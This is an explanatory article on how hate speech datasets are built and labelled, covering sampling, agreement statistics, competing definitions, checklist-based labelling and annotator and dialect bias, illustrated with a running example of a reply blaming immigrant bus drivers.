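# Hate speech datasets: annotation quality, labelling functions and the ethics of labelling

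## What is a hate speech dataset and how is its quality measured?

A hate speech dataset is a collection of texts, usually social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not. Hate speech is, roughly, an attack on people because of a group identity such as race, religion or gender, though the exact definition varies between datasets. Researchers and platforms use these datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort unlabelled posts, and to test how well those classifiers work.

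The labels usually come from people, called annotators, who follow written definitions and instructions known as guidelines. Some projects instead use labelling functions, which are short programs that label posts by rule. Either way, most datasets store a single final answer for each post, the gold label, which later users of the data treat as correct. Wrong gold labels in the training data teach the classifier mistakes, and wrong gold labels in the test data cause the same mistakes to be scored as correct.

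The survey *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) is a good guide to how people build hate speech datasets. The researchers started from a community-maintained catalogue of 124 papers, which has few entries after 2023, and added newer papers from Google Scholar, for a total of 135 datasets in 36 languages. For each dataset, they recorded what its creators reported about definitions, sampling, annotators and checks. They did not relabel any posts or count unreported practices, so a team that trained its annotators well but never mentioned it is counted as having reported no training.

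### From a post to a row of data

Suppose someone replies to a local news story about late buses. The reply blames immigrant drivers and says the town ran better before "that lot" turned up. It contains no slur or threat.

A post first has to be collected, which depends on the platform where it was written. Twitter (now X) supplied data for 70 of the 135 datasets, Facebook for 15 and YouTube for 11.

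Next the builders choose which posts to label. This is difficult because the base rate, the share of posts that are hate speech under the definition in use, is tiny on ordinary social media. The best recent estimate comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which used a random sample of 30,000 original tweets in each of eight languages, drawn from all 375 million public tweets and retweets of a single day in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each tweet. Hate speech made up 0.29% of tweets on average across the languages, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Weighting the languages by their volume of tweets lowers the average to 0.23%, because English is very common on the platform and has a relatively low rate of hate speech.

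In the English sample, 58 of 30,000 tweets were hateful. At that rate, a team would have to label more than half a million randomly sampled English posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Builders therefore search for posts that are more likely to be hateful. By Wang and colleagues' count, 73 of the 135 datasets used keyword searches, 26 collected comments from particular pages or replies to particular accounts, and 25 followed particular users; 47 combined several methods. The bus reply is collected because it contains "immigrant", which is on the search list. If its author had written only "that lot", local readers would have understood the same thing, but the search would have missed it.

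Searching for hate speech raises its base rate in the dataset, but it also fills the dataset with the kinds of hate that the builders thought to search for. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024), an earlier release from the same project as the 2026 study, compared the targets of hate in random tweets with those in academic datasets. Hate aimed at political groups was much more common in the random tweets in two thirds of the 12 languages and countries.

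Under the annotation guidelines, the bus reply is hateful only if blaming a group for bad service counts as an attack and immigrants are a protected group. Published definitions differ on both points. The 2026 study followed Twitter's policy at the time. Annotators chose between "hate" (promoting violence against, or directly attacking, a group defined by race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation), "offensive" (abusive or profane without such a target) and "neutral". Other teams ask a yes-or-no question (34 datasets in the survey) or a series of nested questions (54 datasets), typically whether the post is hateful and then what kind of hate it is.

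Three annotators read the bus reply. Two mark it hateful, while the third takes it for a commuter's complaint and marks it offensive. An outsider often cannot find out whether any of them belongs to the community the reply blames, because 78 of the 135 datasets have no reported information about their annotators' demographics.

A dataset's builders then have to combine the three votes into one gold label. The most common method is a simple majority, which builders used for 48 datasets. For 27 they brought in additional annotators, and for nine they discarded posts on which annotators disagreed. Under majority vote, the bus reply is labelled "hateful", and users of the dataset can't see the disagreement unless the builders also release the individual votes.

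Quality checks vary more than any other stage, and for 69 datasets they are either not described or unclear. Among the rest, dataset creators held meetings to discuss difficult cases for 24 datasets, trained annotators before they began for 13, tested annotators for 12, sometimes with hidden questions, and asked outside experts to review a subset for 10. Tonneau and colleagues did a good deal of checking by these standards. They included four posts with known answers in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator got one wrong. The first author also reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had marked as hate. This review could correct tweets wrongly labelled as hate, but not hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

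Finally, the builders release the data, either as text without usernames or as a list of post identifiers, which lets a post drop out if its author deletes it. The bus reply is now one row containing a sentence and the label "hateful". The row usually leaves out the news story the reply answered and the reason two people gave it that label. If most rows containing "immigrant" are hateful because the builders searched for hateful posts, a classifier trained on the data can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of hate speech.

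### Precision, recall and rarity

A classifier's recall is the share of hateful posts it catches. Its precision is the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. A harmless post that it flags is a false positive, which lowers precision.

The base rate has a large effect on precision and none on recall. For example, if a classifier catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others, its recall is 80% at any base rate. In a keyword-selected dataset of 100,000 posts with a base rate of 30%, it catches 24,000 hateful posts and wrongly flags 700 others, so its precision is 97%. In 100,000 random tweets, at the base rate of 0.29%, the same classifier catches 232 of the 290 hateful tweets and wrongly flags 997 others, so its precision falls to 19%.

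The 2024 *HateDay* paper measured this drop in public models using average precision, which summarises precision across every level of recall. The models averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Rarity does not account for the whole drop, since the models also confused rudeness with hate. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best model scored highest in each sample were offensive but not hateful. The estimates are rough because even 20,000 random tweets per language or country included few hateful ones, with only 31 in the Kenyan sample.

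A classifier with low precision can still be good enough to decide which tweets a human moderator should read first. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the best model for each language scored highest. Tonneau and colleagues had built their labels to audit moderation, and they found little sign that Twitter had made much use of such a ranking. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

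### Measuring agreement

All of these scores treat the gold labels as correct. Researchers usually judge the labels themselves by inter-annotator agreement, which measures how often people who label the same posts give the same answer.

Say that two annotators label 100 posts as follows.

| | B: hate | B: not hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hate** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **A: not hate** | 5 | 85 | 90 |
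| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 posts as hateful or not and agree on 90, so raw agreement is 90%. They agree on only five of the 15 posts that at least one of them called hateful. Most of the agreement comes from posts that neither called hateful.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement that the annotators reached with the agreement they would have reached by luck. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

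κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. To find Pₑ, imagine that each annotator ignored the posts and handed out labels at random while keeping to their usual rate of 10% hate. Both would say "hate" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of posts and "not hate" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so they would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean that the annotators systematically disagree.

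If the same two people had agreed on 90 posts out of 100 and half the posts were hateful, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. Kappa therefore depends on the base rate as well as on how carefully people work, so two datasets with different base rates are hard to compare by kappa alone. In four of the studies that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45 even though raw agreement exceeded 85%. A single vote can also change kappa noticeably in a small sample. In the table above, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.52 if annotator B changed one vote to match annotator A's "hate".

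Cohen's kappa works for exactly two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups by calculating, for each post, the share of annotator pairs that agree. The bus reply had two votes for hateful and one for offensive, so one of the three pairs agrees and the post scores a third. Fleiss' kappa averages these scores across posts and corrects for chance using each label's share of all votes. It requires the same number of labels on every post.

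Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing labels, which is useful when each annotator sees only part of the data. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others, so that on a scale from neutral through offensive to hateful, a disagreement between neutral and hateful counts as worse than one between neighbouring labels. On the 100 posts above, where neither feature matters, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

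The full 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues covers 540,000 tweets, including added samples from four English-speaking countries and extra samples that favoured tweets with many early likes and replies. Thirty-six annotators labelled the tweets, three for each language or country. Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" by the customary bands, though James notes that these are not universally accepted.

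That kappa is a less clear measure of agreement on hate speech in particular, because it covers the three-way choice between hate, offensive and neutral. In the 2024 release, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to one, depending on the language or country, so the overall kappa probably reflects agreement on offensive versus neutral more than agreement on hate. The 2026 study includes a more informative breakdown, in which the researchers sorted 423 hateful tweets by votes. All three annotators chose the hate label for 103 of these tweets, two chose it for 151, and only one chose it for 169. A single vote is not a majority, so the label for those 169 presumably came from the first author's review or from discussion among the annotators.

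### Agreement and validity

Agreement between annotators is evidence that labels are reliable, meaning that a second round of labelling would give similar results. Even perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, doesn't establish that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture what they are supposed to capture. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that treating agreement as evidence of validity is a mistake, because annotators can share a misreading of the concept, apply the same flawed assumption, or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

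Annotators can agree with each other and still label posts wrongly. If two annotators are told to mark a post as hate whenever it contains a slur from a list, they will agree almost perfectly, but both will mark a victim who quotes the abuse she received and miss a hateful reply that contains none of the listed slurs. Annotators can behave similarly without a list. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes untrained crowd workers as prone to "keyword-spotting" and more likely than experts to label a post as hate. In the comparison it draws on, the crowd workers agreed with each other less than the experts did, so keyword-spotting does not reliably produce high agreement. Still, some of the crowd workers' agreement may come from the words in a post and not from any judgement about what the writer meant. James also warns that tight deadlines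 encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement.

Two groups of annotators can also be internally consistent and still measure different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports on two panels of people who rated the same text summaries, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. An automated judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other. The reliability figures did not reveal this problem, and the experiment could not establish which panel, if either, was right. The study covered only summaries and a single dataset, but hate speech leaves at least as much room for two careful groups to read the same post differently.

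Low agreement can result from careless work or vague guidelines, but also from an ambiguous post, such as the bus reply. James recommends that researchers publish evidence of validity next to their agreement figures, such as examples of ambiguous cases or comparisons with an external reference. Such comparisons are hard to make for hate speech. In the 2026 study, only two of the four known-answer posts in each batch tested the hate speech labels, while the other two tested for scams and adult content. The two hate speech posts came from existing hate speech datasets and the first author checked them by hand, so passing showed that an annotator agreed with earlier annotators and with one researcher's reading of the policy.

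## How does the definition of hate speech change the labels?

Whether the reply about immigrant bus drivers is hate speech depends on its annotators' definition, and no authority has settled on one. International human rights law has no formal definition, according to *UN actions against hate speech*, and most UN instruments refer to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence" instead. National laws also differ. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) notes that Belgian criminal law, unlike Dutch criminal law, protects groups defined by their language.

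Dataset builders have to choose a definition of hate speech. Of the 135 datasets Wang and colleagues counted, 71 borrow an earlier definition, 41 have their own and 23 report none.

### Four definitions

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of ten definitions from international bodies, civil society groups and platforms. All ten include a protected group and hostile content. They differ on which groups count, how hostile the content must be, and whether the speaker's purpose matters.

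The UN's 2019 strategy on hate speech defines the term broadly, as any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The strategy lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and leaves the list open with "other identity factor".

The Council of Europe's 2022 recommendation covers expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies hatred, discrimination or violence, and expression that denigrates people for their personal characteristics. It separates speech that states should punish from speech that is harmful but legal. How serious a case is depends partly on the speaker's intent and influence, the audience and the political situation.

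Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which applies to Facebook and Instagram, bans direct attacks on people based on a fixed list of protected characteristics. It protects migrants from only the most severe attacks. In January 2025 Meta loosened the policy and, among other changes, began letting users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, wrote a checklist of 11 criteria for labelling tweets. They derived it partly by inverting the everyday privileges of white people described in an essay, and partly from what they call common sense. A tweet counts as hate speech if it uses a sexist or racial slur, attacks, tries to silence or negatively stereotypes a minority, or criticises one without a well-founded argument. It also counts if it defends xenophobia or sexism, or supports certain hashtags.

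| | Protected groups | Is incitement needed? | Is an insulting tone enough? | Intent and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN, 2019** | Open list | No | Yes, if it concerns identity | Not mentioned |
| **Council of Europe, 2022** | Open list | No | Yes, if it denigrates | Help to decide severity |
| **Meta** | Fixed list, with migrants partly covered | No | Only for the kinds of insult it lists | Quoting hate speech to condemn it is allowed |
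| **Waseem and Hovy** | Minorities, plus sexism | No | Yes, and a slur is enough | No exception for quotation |

These differences change the labels of quite ordinary posts. Take the bus reply, a post in which a woman complains about a stranger and repeats the racial slur he shouted at her, and a post that calls gay people mentally ill. Careful annotators could dispute some of the answers here, but a plain reading of each text gives roughly this:

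| Post | UN | Council of Europe | Meta before 2025 | Meta after January 2025 | Waseem and Hovy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames immigrant drivers for late buses | Probably hate | Probably hate, but mild | Not hate | Not hate | Hate |
| Repeats a slur to report abuse | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate | Hate |
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Hate | Hate | Hate | Not hate | Hate |

The bus reply is pejorative about a group, so it qualifies as hate speech under the UN's wording if being an immigrant is an identity factor. It also meets one of Waseem and Hovy's criteria because it criticises a minority without much of an argument. It is far too mild to count as a severe attack on migrants under Meta's policy.

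The woman's complaint fails the checklist only if the first item is read literally. Waseem and Hovy evidently read it less literally, since they report that their data includes harmless tweets containing clearly offensive words. That is sensible, but it means they never wrote down part of the definition they applied, and another team using the same checklist might not apply that part.

The correct label for the third post depends on the date, even under one company's policy. A classifier trained on a dataset labelled under Meta's 2024 rules would learn to flag posts that Meta now leaves up. Wang and colleagues cite such changes at Meta and X to argue that platform guidelines are an unstable basis for datasets.

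Khurana and colleagues, whose team included a lawyer and a communication scientist, list five things that a definition should settle: which groups it covers, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether the speaker matters, what kind of negative reference to the group is needed, and what effects the post might have. Most definitions leave some of these open. A post that calls all men rubbish fits the UN definition because it is pejorative about gender, but it falls outside Waseem and Hovy's checklist because men are not a minority. Khurana and colleagues suggest that a definition could include dominant groups, exclude them, or include only extreme cases such as calls for violence. A definition that considers the speaker might exempt members of a group who reclaim a slur, or treat a remark by a chief executive as worse than the same remark by a stranger.

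They also give a useful test for the kind of reference to a protected group that makes a threat hate speech. Telling someone they should be locked up is a threat, but it isn't hate speech just because the person belongs to such a group. If the writer adds a slur for that group, the threat becomes hate speech because the slur connects it to the person's identity.

Even datasets in the same language differ in which groups they cover. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) reports that the German dataset DeTox (10,278 tweets) counts attacks on people for their political attitudes as hate speech, and that GAHD (about 11,000 examples), also German, treats poor people as a protected group. A classifier trained on one and tested on the other will be marked wrong on some examples where it correctly follows its training data.

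### What annotators do with a definition

Waseem and Hovy's own labels are a good test of a detailed checklist. They collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them, marking 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and the rest as neither. They then asked an outside annotator, a 25-year-old woman studying gender studies, to review the labels, and agreement was high (kappa 0.84). Two annotators working separately would probably have agreed less, because people who can see an earlier answer tend to accept it.

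Sexism accounted for 85% of the disagreements. Many of the tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, and one told a female contestant that everyone else had worked hard too. Waseem and Hovy had labelled it sexist because it singled out a woman, but the reviewer thought it was about hard work. The checklist includes sexist slurs and the defence of sexism but doesn't define sexism, so each side relied on its own idea of what counts as sexist.

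Waseem and Hovy attribute most of these disagreements to missing context, which no wording of the definition can supply. Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak (2022) found in *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* that annotators produce better labels when they can see a post's context.

A short definition seems to help much less than a checklist. For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and first labelled them themselves. All six knew the published definitions, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38. They then randomly assigned 56 people to one of two versions of an online survey. In one, 25 people saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and above every tweet. In the other, 31 people saw no definition and went by their own opinion.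 Everyone judged whether each of the same 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and was not consistently higher in the group that saw the definition. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

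The definition changed people's answers but did not make them agree more. Those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. People who saw the definition also gave the same answer to the hate speech question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. This makes sense because Twitter's definition lists things that users may not do, so anyone who decides that a tweet fits it has more or less decided to ban it.

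The share of people who called each tweet hate speech in one group also correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. So people roughly agreed on which tweets were worse but disagreed on how bad a tweet had to be to count as hate speech. With only 20 tweets, the alphas are rough estimates, but the study gives little reason to think that a paragraph-long definition will make people agree on that threshold.

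In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested longer instructions. They randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
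| Control | Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The control group is the most informative because its annotators had a definition and a question that discouraged personal opinion, yet agreed no better than people who reported their feelings. The two groups also disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that annotators with a short definition mostly apply their own view. This fits what Ross and colleagues found four years earlier. Full guidelines raised agreement, presumably because they settle cases on which people would otherwise disagree. High agreement doesn't mean the guidelines are right, though.

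Röttger and colleagues use the experiment to illustrate two kinds of annotation. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's builders define hate speech and the annotators apply that definition. This suits a platform that has to enforce one policy consistently. If annotators disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap, and the builders can fix either. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them.

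Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write and exclude some other views. Röttger and colleagues mention a 300-page set for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower leaked in 2021, and even these guidelines leave gaps. The people who write guidelines also decide whose idea of hate speech goes into the data, and may leave out the groups that the speech is about.

Descriptive annotation is more like a survey. Dataset builders ask annotators what they think and keep the range of answers, so researchers can study who finds what hateful and which posts divide people. It shares the sampling problem of surveys, because a handful of annotators per post can't represent a population. One toxicity study used 641 annotators, but for only 15 posts. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, because a careless label looks the same as a sincere minority opinion.

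Röttger and colleagues don't consider either kind better, but they criticize most builders for choosing neither and ending up with labels that don't follow a single rule or represent a range of opinion. Khurana and colleagues find a similar problem. Most of the datasets they looked at are meant for training classifiers, which calls for consistent labels, yet many have definitions loose enough to let in annotators' personal opinions. For example, the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues separates hateful tweets from merely offensive ones but doesn't list the groups that count as targets.

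### Classes that share a name

Loose or conflicting definitions matter most when researchers combine datasets or compare results across them. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) examines six English datasets to see whether classes with the same or similar names contain similar posts.

Definitions of hate speech differ widely between datasets. HatEval, a dataset about hate speech against women and immigrants, lists many criteria, including linking someone's origin to crime or laziness and portraying a group as competitors for government resources. Davidson and colleagues define hate speech by expressions of hatred and the intention to humiliate or insult. In a set of Wikipedia comments from a public competition, "identity hate" is one of several kinds of toxicity, and Fortuna and colleagues could find no definition for any of them. The labels in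 that set also contradict its own scheme, because 54 comments are labelled "identity hate" but not "toxic", the broader label that should include it.

To compare the posts, the researchers turned each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meanings of its words, and averaged the vectors in each class. Classes with similar vocabulary end up close together. The hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset was close to HatEval's and to the Wikipedia "identity hate" class, but further from the hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's data. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to Wikipedia's general "toxic" class than to tweets that another team had labelled misogynous. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, was much better at finding "hate speech" in some datasets than in others.

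Definitions explain only part of the difference between classes. Averages of words also reflect the topic and the platform, and Waseem and Hovy's data contains many tweets about a cooking show and about Islam. Nine users wrote all of its racist tweets, which may be why "racism" there was the most uniform class that Fortuna and colleagues measured. Merging two "hate speech" classes combines all of these differences, whatever their cause.

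Relabelling the same posts under a different definition removes the differences in topic and platform. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) needed test data that followed the UN definition for *Explain the Flag*, so they took 1,600 tweets from existing collections (600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek). Eighteen annotators from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety relabelled them, with three annotators per tweet choosing "yes", "unsure" or "no".

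| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| New majority label matches the original label | 66% | 57% | 72% |
| The same, for tweets on which all three annotators were sure and agreed | 71% | 58% | 76% |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the new annotators | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The French result is the most striking because its 57% match with the original labels is barely better than chance. Random labels would have matched about half the time, since the researchers had aimed for a roughly even mix of hateful and harmless tweets. Difficulty in judging the French tweets doesn't explain the low match, because the French annotators agreed with each other more than the English or Greek ones did, and leaving out every doubtful tweet raised the match by only one point.

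The Greek mismatch arises because the original dataset labels offensive language of all kinds, much of which has nothing to do with identity. The English mismatch often went the other way, with tweets that were clearly derogatory about a group originally labelled "not hate". Liartis and colleagues contradict themselves about the French labels. In their main text, they write that the original builders wrongly counted many aggressive tweets as hate speech, which would make the original definition broader than the UN's, but in an appendix they describe that definition as narrower.

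The study also can't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the annotators, since both changed at once. Some of the original labels may be mistakes. The researchers picked the tweets to cover many kinds of target, so the percentages don't estimate how many labels are wrong in the source collections. Still, a team that used the original French labels to test a classifier built on the UN definition would have learned almost nothing about how well the classifier worked.

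### Splitting the definition into questions

*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a study of comments on Maltese news reports about migration and LGBTIQ+ issues, argues that hate speech lies on a continuum of discriminatory language and is often indirect. It proposes an annotation scheme that leaves out the label "hate speech".

Girón and colleagues have turned a similar idea into an automatic method, xList-Hate. It consists of ten yes-or-no questions about a post:

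1. Does it target someone for a protected characteristic?
2. Is it derogatory about that characteristic?
3. Does it use slurs or negative stereotypes?
4. Does it dehumanise or demonise a group?
5. Does it blame a group for social problems?
6. Does it call for exclusion or discrimination?
7. Does it threaten or wish harm?
8. Does it call on others to commit violence?
9. Does the speaker seem to mean it, as opposed to quoting or joking?
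10. Would a member of the group reasonably feel attacked because of their identity?

A language model answers each question separately, without seeing its other answers or being asked for the final label. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then rules, then turns the ten answers into "hate" or "not hate". The researchers fit the tree to the labels of an existing dataset, so the questions stay the same across datasets and only the rules change.

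The bus reply would get "yes" for target, derogatory tone and blame, and "no" for threats and calls for violence. A decision tree fitted to labels that follow Waseem and Hovy's checklist would probably label it hate, and one fitted to labels that follow Meta's policy would not. With either tree, a reader can see which answer determined the label.

The method was tested on five benchmarks with eight open-weight models and scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, the largest model scored 0.605 when asked directly for the label and 0.802 with the checklist. The comparison somewhat favors the checklist, because its prompts contained explanations and worked examples and its trees were trained on other datasets, while the direct prompt had none of these.

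When the same model was trained on HateXplain in the usual way, it still did better on that dataset than the checklist, scoring 0.915 against 0.837. On four other benchmarks, its average fell to 0.864, while the checklist's rose to 0.883. That advantage is small, and it depended on the training set. With Measuring Hate Speech, which is larger and more varied, ordinary training was ahead on the unfamiliar benchmarks as well. The checklist kept more of its performance when the data changed, but partly because its scores on familiar data were lower to begin with.

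The trees depended mostly on the questions about dehumanisation, threats, slurs, sincerity and incitement. They depended very little on the question about a protected target, which is the core of nearly every definition. Girón and colleagues think that this question is redundant, because posts that dehumanise people nearly always target a group. Another possibility is that some of the datasets never reliably required a protected target, and label severe abuse of any kind as hate.

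Splitting the definition into questions still requires choosing which characteristics are protected. The instructions for the first question exclude political belief and occupation, so a post calling for the death of everyone who voted for a certain policy has no protected target. Liartis and colleagues work from the UN definition, which has an open list, and include both political affiliation and occupation in their own list of identity characteristics. Two teams could therefore follow their instructions perfectly and give that post opposite labels.

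The checklist's answers also depend on who seems to be speaking. In one of the paper's examples, a post combines a demeaning remark with a form of a racial slur that is common in Black American speech. The original annotators labelled the post as not hateful, but the checklist classified it as hate. Girón and colleagues treat the original label as a mistake. It may be one, but the annotators may also have thought the writer belonged to the group the slur targets. Khurana and colleagues want a definition of hate speech to settle such questions about speakers in advance.

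### Should there be one definition?

Researchers disagree about whether to work towards a common definition. Wang and colleagues report that Poletto and colleagues, in a 2021 survey of 64 datasets, argued for shared frameworks and benchmarks. Fortuna and colleagues lean the same way, and want dataset builders to stop inventing new categories for concepts that already have a name and to show how any new category relates to existing categories. The practical case is strong because without common categories, teams duplicate each other's work, can't pool their data, and can't tell whether one classifier is better than another or was just tested on an easier definition.

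Wang and colleagues think that each dataset should openly state its own definition of hate speech, suited to its purpose. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's idea of an ideal type, a simplified model that emphasizes the features an observer cares about and plays down the rest. On this view, every definition of hate speech leaves something out. A definition built around slurs and insults, for instance, will miss antisemitic conspiracy theories that make coded claims about global control. Wang and colleagues would judge a dataset by how well it serves its stated aim.

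The experiments on annotators weaken the case for a common definition. More than half of the datasets in Wang and colleagues' survey already borrow a definition, but the results from Ross and colleagues and from Röttger and colleagues suggest that people who share a short definition still disagree about what counts as hate speech. A common standard would need detailed guidelines, with rulings on dominant groups, reclaimed slurs and political affiliation. Belgian and Dutch prosecutors, Meta and a university laboratory seem unlikely to accept, or to need, the same guidelines.

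But separate definitions only work if dataset builders write them down in enough detail for others to use, and not all of them do. Missing detail matters little to a platform enforcing its own rules, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to compare hate speech between countries or reuse old data for a new classifier.

Khurana and colleagues' criteria are a workable compromise, and the ten questions of xList-Hate are similar. If dataset builders used the same list of questions and published their own answers, others could see exactly where two datasets differ and sometimes convert one set of labels into the other. That would require annotators to record an answer to each question, which takes longer than giving a single label. People would also have to agree on the separate questions more often than they agree on whether something is hate speech. Girón and colleagues put the xList-Hate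 questions only to language models, so their results don't show whether people would.

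## How much do the labels depend on who the annotators are?

Two of the three annotators who read the bus reply marked it hateful. Another three might have split the other way, partly by chance and partly because of who they were. Researchers have given the same posts to annotators with different training, backgrounds and politics, and found differences between groups that range from barely measurable to large. Annotators' beliefs and knowledge often matter more than their race or gender.

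Many of these researchers asked annotators about toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. They usually defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

### Experts and crowd workers

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists, who served as experts, with labels from crowd workers recruited without selection. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the crowd workers were more likely to wrongly label tweets as racist or sexist. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels also performed better. The activists' judgement was the standard for which labels were wrong, so the comparison shows that expertise changes labels but can't prove that the experts were right.

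Experts can share a bias too. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five predicted abuse much more often for tweets in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, than for tweets in Standard American English. Goyal and colleagues point out that even a classifier trained on expert labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of white-aligned ones.

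### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of this bias in two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets (Davidson and colleagues, 2017) and one of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and correlated the estimate with the labels. African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

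The correlations with the hate labels were far weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14, so the dialect skew was mostly in the milder category. A team that merged "offensive" and "hate speech" into one class would carry that skew into its hate speech labels.

These correlations don't prove that annotators misjudged anything. Collection of the smaller dataset started from a list of 1,000 hate speech terms, so its tweets in African American English may not be typical of the dialect.

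An experiment gives stronger evidence. Sap, Card and colleagues took 1,351 tweets and collected five labels for each under three conditions, with different crowd workers in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

| | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Likely race considered |
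|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the annotator | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The differences from the tweet-only group are all statistically significant, except the effect of showing the dialect on whether annotators were offended themselves. The tweets were the same, so some of the "offensive" labels must have come from what annotators did not know or consider. For example, they may not have realised that a word that sounds hostile to an outsider can be an ordinary greeting.

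The researchers acknowledge that annotators may also have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the annotators were white. The experiment shows that a line or two of context can change the labels, but it doesn't establish which labels are correct.

### From skewed labels to a skewed classifier

Majority voting can widen differences between groups of annotators. Suppose that annotators who don't know a dialect have a 55% chance of calling a certain kind of post offensive, and annotators who know it have a 45% chance. If three independent annotators from the same group label each post, the majority label is "offensive" 57.5% of the time for the first group and 42.5% for the second, so a 10-point gap between annotators becomes a 15-point gap between gold labels.

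A classifier learns patterns that predict the annotators' labels. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but mistakes in one direction don't. If annotators keep marking harmless posts in one dialect as offensive, the classifier learns to treat that dialect's words and spellings as signs of offence.

Sap and colleagues measured the result by training a classifier on the smaller of their two datasets and testing it on tweets it had not seen:

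| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets labelled offensive or hateful that it called harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |

The classifier is more accurate on the dialect it treats worse. Annotators had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicts "offensive" usually matches the gold labels. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem.

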